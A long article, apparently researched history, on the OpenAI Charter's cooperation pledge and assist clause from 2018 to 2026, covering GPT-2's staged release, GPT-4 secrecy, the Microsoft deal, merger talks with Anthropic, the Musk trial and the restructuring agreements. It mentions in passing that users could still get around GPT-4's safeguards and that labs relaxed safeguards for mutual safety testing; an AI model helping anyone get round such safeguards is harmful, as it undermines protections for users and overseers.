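# The "Cooperative Orientation" pledge in the OpenAI Charter, 2018 to 2026

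## What the 2018 Charter promised

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. On 9 April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles about a page long. The October 2025 agreements under which two state attorneys general accepted the company's reorganisation still refer to the Charter. In the Charter's last section, two short paragraphs titled "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to cooperate with other institutions and provide public goods, and warned that it would probably publish less of its research over time.

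OpenAI had no income from products when it made these promises. Donations brought in 99.9% of its $50 million revenue in 2018, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which gathers the nonprofit's tax filings. It had 113 employees and spent $51.5 million that year, 80% more than the year before, according to the copy of its return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Its leaders did not expect donations to keep up with spending, so OpenAI was about to need investors when it wrote the Charter. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that by late March 2018 Sam Altman, one of the founders, was working on a scheme to let large companies invest for a capped return.

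OpenAI presented the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. An organisation that believes this has a reason to cooperate that an ordinary company lacks, since a rival's success can fulfil its mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later interpreted the passage as placing OpenAI's competitive and financial goals below its charitable purpose.

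### The Cooperative orientation section

The section's three sentences contain a promise, an aim, a commitment and a forecast. Each needs its own test, because judging them together can easily make an assessment of OpenAI too harsh or too lenient.

In the Charter, OpenAI promises that it "will actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions", with no condition or end date. The word "actively" makes the promise slightly more demanding, since it implies that OpenAI will sometimes initiate cooperation rather than only respond to requests. Joint papers, shared tests of one another's models or work with a standards body would all count as keeping the promise. OpenAI would break it by withdrawing from such work for a long stretch, or by obstructing outsiders who wanted to do it. But the Charter doesn't specify how much cooperation is required or with which institutions, and it is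 unclear whether rival companies count as "research institutions". One joint project a year would arguably satisfy the wording, so the promise is hard to break outright, and OpenAI can easily claim credit for keeping it.

OpenAI also wrote that it would "seek to create a global community" working on the challenges of AGI. OpenAI could be faithful to this aim even if no such community ever formed, provided it made a real attempt, such as convening other developers or backing an international body. Giving up the attempt would be a failure, and so, plausibly, would working against other people's attempts. Because the community is meant to be global, an arrangement among a few American companies would be at best a step toward the aim.

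The Charter's next commitment is to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. Published papers, open code and technical standards fit this definition, but paid subscriptions do not. OpenAI's example was "publishing most of our AI research", which it introduced with the word "Today", describing its practice in 2018 without undertaking to continue it. OpenAI could therefore stop publishing most of its research without breaking the commitment, but only if it provided other public goods of this kind.

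OpenAI forecast that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This is a prediction rather than a promise, but it gives a reason for the decline. If OpenAI published less in order to hold a lead over competitors, the decline would match the forecast but the reason would not, and the Charter would not justify it. OpenAI also expected the same concerns to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Alongside the public goods commitment, the natural reading is that safety and policy work would replace the withheld papers, so a fall in both would be hard to reconcile with the section. Read strictly, though, the wording covers only the importance of such sharing, so OpenAI could consider it increasingly important and still do little of it.

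### The assist clause

The Charter makes a more drastic promise under "Long-term safety". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This assist clause is conditional and concerns a single rival, whereas the promise to cooperate is general and always applies. OpenAI could be bound to cooperate for decades without the assist clause ever applying. It could also have an excellent record of joint papers and still refuse to stop competing when the clause did apply.

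The clause came from a worry about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Suppose two laboratories are each a year from AGI and would each like to spend an extra six months on testing. Each expects to lose if it is the only one to do the extra testing, so neither does it, though both would prefer that both did. If the laboratory that is slightly behind drops out and helps the leader, the leader has time for the extra six months. Greg Brockman, another founder, expressed the same worry ("It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies") in an email to Elon Musk ten weeks before the Charter appeared.

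"Technical leadership", the section between these two promises, is in tension with both. There OpenAI held that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Governments and other developers may well listen more to people who build the strongest systems, and a laboratory far behind has little help to offer a leader. But a laboratory that must stay at the frontier is competing in the race, and any useful research it shares makes it harder to stay there. OpenAI included no rule for deciding which principle takes priority.

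The Charter gave an example of when the assist clause might apply: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI judged that a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and that its own chance was much lower, the condition would be met and OpenAI should begin working out how to stop competing and help. At 40%, the condition would not be met and OpenAI could keep competing. But the Charter said only that a typical condition "might be" this one, so OpenAI could also step aside at 40% or keep competing at 60%. The Charter also did not say what would happen if a rival's odds fell from 60% to 40% after OpenAI had already lent it staff.

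In the final case, both laboratories have a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years. The rival passes the numerical test, but it is not clearly going to reach AGI "before we do", so on a plain reading the clause does not apply. OpenAI said it feared this kind of race. If the two chances were independent, the probability that at least one laboratory succeeds would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84%, and the probability that both do would be 36%. Real laboratories use similar methods, so their results would probably be correlated, which lowers the first figure and raises the second. A matching clause at the rival would not help much, because each side could wait for the other to pull ahead.

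OpenAI would presumably have to estimate the rival's chances itself, though it cannot see inside the rival's laboratory and its own staff and backers stand to gain from a low estimate. Someone must also decide whether the rival is "value-aligned", and the Charter does not say whose values count or whether a state laboratory or a company with shareholders could qualify. A competitor can nearly always find grounds for calling another reckless. If the leader really is reckless, the assist clause does not apply, and the "Technical leadership" section still gives OpenAI a reason to speed up.

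"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety findings to handing over researchers, computers and trained models. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which would also need the rival's consent. The Charter does not mention merging, but a draft blog post that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 described OpenAI as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received nothing.

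### Earlier wording and the tax returns

Much of the Charter's cooperation section builds on OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015. The announcement said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, as papers, blog posts or code, and would collaborate freely with people at many institutions. The 2018 Charter replaced that encouragement with a statement that OpenAI currently published most of its AI research, and warned that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publishing in the future. It also made the commitment to collaborate firmer and added policy institutions to the list of partners.

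The change of mind about publishing predated the Charter. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) released the exchange while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) dates Sutskever's email to 2016. In public, OpenAI still spoke of openness. Its tax return for that year, which Siviq reproduces, has a mission statement that ends with the hope of building AI "as part of a larger community" and the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

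Those words disappeared from the return for 2018. Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found the deletion there. Gioino (2026) found the old wording only in the returns for 2016 and 2017, as reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6times in 9 years*. Although the return covers 2018, OpenAI's chief operating officer signed it on 15 November 2019, nineteen months after the Charter came out. In the same return, OpenAI listed the Charter's release among its achievements for the year.

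Willison points out that the mission statement on a tax return has legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. Even so, the deletion is limited evidence, since OpenAI kept the line about wanting to "help the world build safe AI technology" and did not explain the cut in the return. Removing the words on open sharing was consistent with the Charter's forecast, and arguably more honest than keeping them. It is harder to explain why OpenAI also dropped the reference to a larger community, since it had just said publicly that it sought to create one.

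### Drafting and first readers

OpenAI said that it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. The authorship of individual sentences is mostly unknown. Brockman's email of 31 January 2018 contains rough versions of several of the ideas under the heading "Moral high ground": a fiduciary duty to humanity, a refusal to race to the finish, and policy advice to governments. He also wanted OpenAI to "be perceived as a place that provides public good to the research community". He wrote in the same email that OpenAI did not encourage paper writing, which seems inconsistent with the founding announcement.

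That same night, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla, made a competitive argument against openness. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, doing research in the open might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and said he agreed. OpenAI's leaders had thus read a competitive reason for publishing less two months before the Charter, which gives only safety and security as reasons. Nothing in the emails connects Karpathy's argument to the Charter.

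Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The cooperation section in that draft matches the published one word for word, and so does the assist clause, apart from punctuation and a numeral. The draft defined AGI differently, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative" work. Removing "creative" brought routine and perhaps manual work into the comparison. That probably makes the definition of AGI harder to meet, and so too the "success" condition that would trigger the assist clause.

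Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and later head of its rival Anthropic, is the only person reporting has linked to the assist clause. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reported that Amodei's notes show him advocating a "merge and assist" clause for the Charter. He made it his top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, which reportedly ended with Microsoft able to veto such a merger. The evidence is Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's account of Amodei's private notes, and it shows that he pressed for the idea but not whether he drafted the wording.

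Nine days after the Charter's publication, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached the full text to his testimony of 18 April 2018 to a US House subcommittee on information technology. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he described the Charter as a document that "commits our own organization to a set of principles", and argued that it should become easier for private companies to make such public commitments. He also urged developers to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses", which is the safety argument for publishing less. Because OpenAI offered lawmakers the Charter as an example for others to follow, it is difficult to dismiss the text later as a loose statement of hopes.

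The Charter was well received among people who worried about AI risk. In its newsletter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, highlighted the forecast about publishing and the concern over late-stage races without giving an opinion on either. On LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in the field, one member quoted the assist clause and the public goods paragraph, considered them very good and rather important news, and thought their tone too sincere for a mere concession to critics. Nobody else on the forum seemed to have mentioned the Charter, and the member wondered whether their own enthusiasm was naive.

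## From publishing research to withholding it, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model for nine months on safety grounds and then published it in full. By 2023 it was selling access to a far stronger model while keeping secret nearly everything about how it was built, partly to stay ahead of competitors. Its cooperation with other institutions grew over the same period, mostly through voluntary arrangements. The assist clause came up in two episodes, and participants' recollections of each differ.

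### The staged release of GPT-2

In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and first invoked the Charter's forecast about publishing. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write its own. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI declined to release the full model, the dataset or the training code because people could use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version, quoted the Charter, and called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong.

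When OpenAI first withheld the model, it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review noted that it then adopted "staged release" in May. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions, while watching for misuse.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
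| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI also gave the larger versions to outside researchers before releasing them to the public, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the text after someone had retrained GPT-2 on specialised material. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on the whole process, OpenAI explained that the pauses between versions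 left time to analyse risks and benefits.

The partners found that the model was persuasive and that people could adapt it for propaganda. In one Cornell group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human articles, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones out of 10,000, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

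When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. It also argued that the last step added little risk. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. But a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor can take a long series of small steps without any of them looking dangerous.

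Many researchers had objected from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively because they thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider misuse before releasing a model.

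A more practical objection is that withholding a model achieves little if others can build the same thing. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But none of them had publicly released a full-size model, and two teams had explicitly copied the staged approach. So OpenAI had gained some time, though partly because others also held back their models. OpenAI found its conversations with other groups awkward, because they involved secret systems and it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation.

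Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the original fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. He is probably right about GPT-2's effects. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, since OpenAI could not have known the effects in February 2019 and people waited only nine months for the full model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended staged release, but pointed out that a leak can defeat it, as happened to the image generator Stable Diffusion within 12 days.

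GPT-2 is the best example of OpenAI following its Charter. The company published less for the reason stated in the Charter, shared more safety research instead, and eventually released the model as a public good.

### GPT-4 and the competitive reason

Iterative deployment kept the gradual approach of 2019 but dropped its last step, the release of the full model. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, but outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's interface. With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI withheld technical details too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training method or dataset construction. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

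The Charter had mentioned only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Jeremy Kahn (2023) of Fortune that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew capable of serious harm.

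Sutskever also offered a more principled defence. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he told The Verge about OpenAI's earlier openness (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that AGI will be extremely powerful, so it makes no sense to give it away. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (April 2023), he acknowledged that open models prevent their builders from concentrating power, but thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models. He added that current capabilities were not that high. His argument resembles what he had told Musk privately in 2016, and it is a reasonable case for closing future models, but it does much less to explain why OpenAI concealed the size of GPT-4.

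Critics thought the secrecy could itself harm safety. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data. The Verge's article, which downes.ca reproduces, reported a worry that it would be harder for outsiders to develop safeguards.

OpenAI has a good defence in the wording of the Charter, which did not promise that it would keep publishing most of its research and also required it to stay at the frontier. But readers in 2018 would have expected OpenAI to withhold research that was dangerous to publish, and its chief scientist said it was withholding research mainly because publishing would help competitors.

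The Charter had also led readers to expect more safety research as ordinary publishing declined, and in this respect the GPT-4 report was better than its critics suggested. OpenAI described the model's risks and its attempts to reduce them at length, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also admitted that users could still get around the safeguards, released its software for testing models, and said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. Researchers could learn a good deal about how OpenAI had tested GPT-4, but they could not reproduce most of the work without the training details.

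Four months later OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the team received between 1% and 2%, citing four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Researchers also believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", according to Tech Brew, but said that OpenAI would still run safety projects. If the reported figures are right, safety research expanded far less than OpenAI had promised.

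### Why competitors might cooperate on safety

Four years before GPT-4, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then affiliated with OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why competing companies that would prefer to build safe systems might fail to do so. They argued that safety testing takes time and money, and that a slower company can lose customers, data and scarce talent if the first to market wins them. The result is the race that the Charter had warned of, which leaves the companies in roughly the same order as before but with more dangerous products.

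Other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, also reward speed, but Askell and her colleagues suggested that regulation, lawsuits and informed customers hold them to an acceptable safety standard. They expected all of these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers and regulators cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

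They then modelled the choice as a game between two companies, each of which can cooperate by investing enough in safety or defect by failing to. Let *p* be the probability that the first company assigns to the other's cooperating. Its payoffs are *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is rational for it when

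*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (high *p*), gain a lot from mutual cooperation (high *a*), lose little if the other side cheats (high *b*), gain little from cheating (low *c*), and fear the outcome in which everyone cheats (low *d*).

With the made-up values *a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 2, a company should cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. If some protection for the careful company raises *b* to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. But if *b* stays at 0 and winning the race becomes valuable enough to raise *c* to 8, the company should not cooperate, however much it trusts its rival. The promise of a huge prize for the first AGI is therefore a serious problem for any voluntary arrangement.

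Askell and colleagues proposed four remedies: correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. They said that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. Separately, they cited the assist clause as an example of a step developers could take when two leaders are close together and the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

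Their analysis has limits, most of which they acknowledged. It assumes at least a moderate advantage for the first mover, although latecomers do better in many markets, and it treats cooperation as all or nothing. Its implications for the secrecy around GPT-4 are mixed. Keeping rivals behind could reduce the pressure on the leader to rush, and Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. But companies build trust by being open about their work, and a rival that cannot see what the leader is doing may assume the worst and speed up.

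### The Forum and the safety institutes

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and shared practices on the safety of the most advanced models. Members had to show a commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects, but they did not have to let one another inspect their models and could not make one another delay a release. OpenAI could fairly count this as active cooperation, though four American companies fall far short of the "global community" it had said it would seek to create.

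The agreements of 2024 were more specific. In August the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with it on research into testing and reducing risks. The next month OpenAI said it had also formalised an agreement with the UK's institute and had given both institutes early access to a research version of its o1 model. These agreements let outsiders look for problems before the public encountered them, but they remained voluntary, and OpenAI still decided whether to release its models.

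In their 2019 paper, Askell and her co-authors compared two attempts at self-regulation, one by American chemical companies and one by the operators of nuclear power plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had accepted some government testing, but the institutes testing its models had no comparable power to punish a company that ignored their findings.

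### The assist clause and Microsoft, 2019

OpenAI's need for money strained the more drastic promise much earlier. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, which could pay investors a limited return and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) said that the company's duty to the Charter would always come first, and that investors and employees signed agreements accepting this even at the expense of their financial stake. Altman had earlier shown Musk a draft with a sentence about merging with a value-aligned organisation, and the announcement kept that sentence.

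Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that summer. According to the New Yorker investigation, as quoted in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed during the negotiations to preserve the assist clause, the top item on Dario Amodei's list of safety demands. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied it existed. Amodei then read it aloud and had another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember the exchange.

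If Microsoft did have this veto, it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI announced in March, because an investor that has agreed to put the Charter first should not be able to stop OpenAI from acting on it. But OpenAI could still have stopped competing with a rival or lent it researchers without merging. The provision would have removed the most complete form of assistance but left the clause formally intact, so Amodei's "eighty per cent" looks too high.

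Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. He now runs a rival company and benefits commercially when people distrust Altman. This is less of a reason to doubt his notes on his years at OpenAI, because he took them before the two companies were rivals. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the internal memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Most such allegations are difficult to settle years later, but the existence of a merger veto is easier to check because it would be written in the contract.

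### The merger talks with Anthropic, 2023

The board came closest to merging OpenAI with a rival in November 2023, just after dismissing Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the board dismissed him over concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Those concerns had little to do with the assist clause.

Sutskever, who was also on the board and had supported the dismissal, said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that the board learned of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership on Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic expressed "excitement" (also reported in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*) but raised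 practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

Toner publicly disputed this account after the deposition came out, according to Marketing AI Institute. The same article reports that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Sutskever was not a neutral witness either, since he had opposed the merger, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

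The talks do not fit the assist clause well. None of these accounts mentions an estimate of Anthropic's chances of reaching AGI first, and OpenAI had the stronger public model at the time. A simpler explanation is that the board had just removed its chief executive, needed someone to run the company, and knew that Anthropic's leaders had worked there and cared about safety. A merger would have ended one competitive race and so served the clause's purpose, but the directors could have wanted it without thinking about the clause.

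Sutskever recalled OpenAI's executives warning the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. The Charter allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping others succeed, so her reported answer is at least a possible reading of it. Sutskever disagreed with her and later signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement, which he said was an attempt to save the company. Altman returned within the week.

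## The pledge in court, in state agreements and in new principles, 2025 to mid-2026

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The new company would run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would keep shares and pursue charitable projects but lose control. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal court for permission to argue against the plan in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that most of them had worked in AI safety or policy.

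They argued that shareholders would never let OpenAI honor the assist clause. If a careful rival were about to reach AGI first, OpenAI would have to give up the race, and its shares would probably lose much of their value. A nonprofit board could accept that loss because it has no owners to compensate. Shareholders, according to the passage quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, would instead want to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". OpenAI could therefore "no longer credibly commit" to the clause. The damage would begin well before any rival got close to AGI, because a leading rival that doubts OpenAI will step aside has less reason to slow down.

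This is a good argument about incentives, but it makes the arrangement that the former employees wanted to keep look better than it was. If Dario Amodei's account of the 2019 negotiations is right, Microsoft could already block a merger while the nonprofit was in full control.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration, calling the Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". By then he worked at Anthropic, which stood to gain if OpenAI ever had to yield. But he told Goldman that he also had a large part of his savings in OpenAI shares and could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

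OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would not change. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", was itself a public benefit corporation. That is a fair point about the structure, but it does not answer the former employees' question of how a company with that structure could keep the assist clause's promise to stop competing.

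Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she then had to decide. She did not rule on whether the former employees were right. Earlier in the case, when Musk was asking her to block the reorganisation, she had accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group.

### The trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and the Charter played only a small part in it. Musk claimed that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, but he had left OpenAI's board before the Charter came out. Under questioning, he acknowledged that no contract governed his donation. He had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and its "corporate charter", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), a phrase that normally means a certificate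 of incorporation.

Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology "as required by OpenAI's founding charter". The 2018 Charter contains no such requirement. Molo probably meant OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which does mention open-sourcing technology.

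The judge also kept the trial narrow, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some of the testimony was still relevant to the Charter. Rosie Campbell, apparently the Rosemary Campbell who had signed the brief, had worked on a team that prepared for the risks of AGI until OpenAI dissolved it in late 2024. She testified that the mission would be hard to achieve without such work, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. When OpenAI's lawyers pressed her, she agreed that commercial products needed computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI had taken the opposite view in the Charter's "Technical leadership" section.

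According to Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner confirmed that in November 2023 the board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive, which she called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

On 18 May the jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept the Charter or was required to.

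### The restructuring agreements

The Charter's best claim to legal force comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. Both objected to OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan. In May 2025, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. In October, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the revised plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the new company, OpenAI PBC, and the sole power to appoint its directors.

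OpenAI agreed in paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the PBC will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Read narrowly, this only requires the PBC to keep the Charter on a website, and the quoted clause only describes the document. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is firmer because it lists "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter among the commitments that Delaware secured.

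OpenAI accepted much stricter terms on other matters. Under paragraph 19, it must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Editing the Charter is not on that list, nor is it among the changes in paragraph 7 for which the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval. Paragraph 19 does mention the "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the certificate of incorporation. The memorandum identifies the Charter only by its web address, without a date or an attached copy. OpenAI could argue that an edited page at the same address still satisfies paragraph 4, and California could answer that it had agreed to the text as it stood in October 2025.

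If OpenAI deleted the Charter, California could claim a clear breach. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. A case would be much harder to win if OpenAI left the Charter online but stopped cooperating with anyone. California would have to show that the words "will use" create a separate duty, and then persuade a judge that OpenAI had fallen short of "actively" cooperating, a term the Charter does not define.

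*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), by the campaign Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee, calls the adoption of the Charter an important concession because OpenAI had recommitted itself to the assist clause. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who described the Charter as "one of the key concessions that we got". But the campaign concluded that the clause would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not. That leaves enforcement to the two attorneys general. A rival laboratory or a disappointed employee probably could not use the agreements to make OpenAI honour the clause.

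The Charter had a stronger position before the reorganisation. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's previous company, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In OpenAI PBC, the mission has that priority only on safety and security issues, where the directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule binds the directors because it is in the certificate of incorporation.

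The rule might also preserve the assist clause. OpenAI wrote the clause out of concern for safety, and if the directors treated a decision to stop competing as a safety issue, they would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. If they treated it as a business decision, they could weigh that cost. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". There is some evidence that the rule has practical effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had met no resistance. Delaying a model is a far smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete, though.

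The nonprofit now has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, and it will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion on the October 2025 figures. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would bias the nonprofit toward speed. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is itself a large shareholder, although the former employees had contrasted a disinterested nonprofit with self-interested shareholders. All but one of the Foundation's directors at the time of the reorganisation also sat on the PBC's board.

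### Cooperation with Anthropic and subpoenas to critics

In the early summer of 2025, while the attorneys general were reviewing the plan, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. This was one of OpenAI's clearest acts of cooperation with a competitor. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. They published the results on 27 August.

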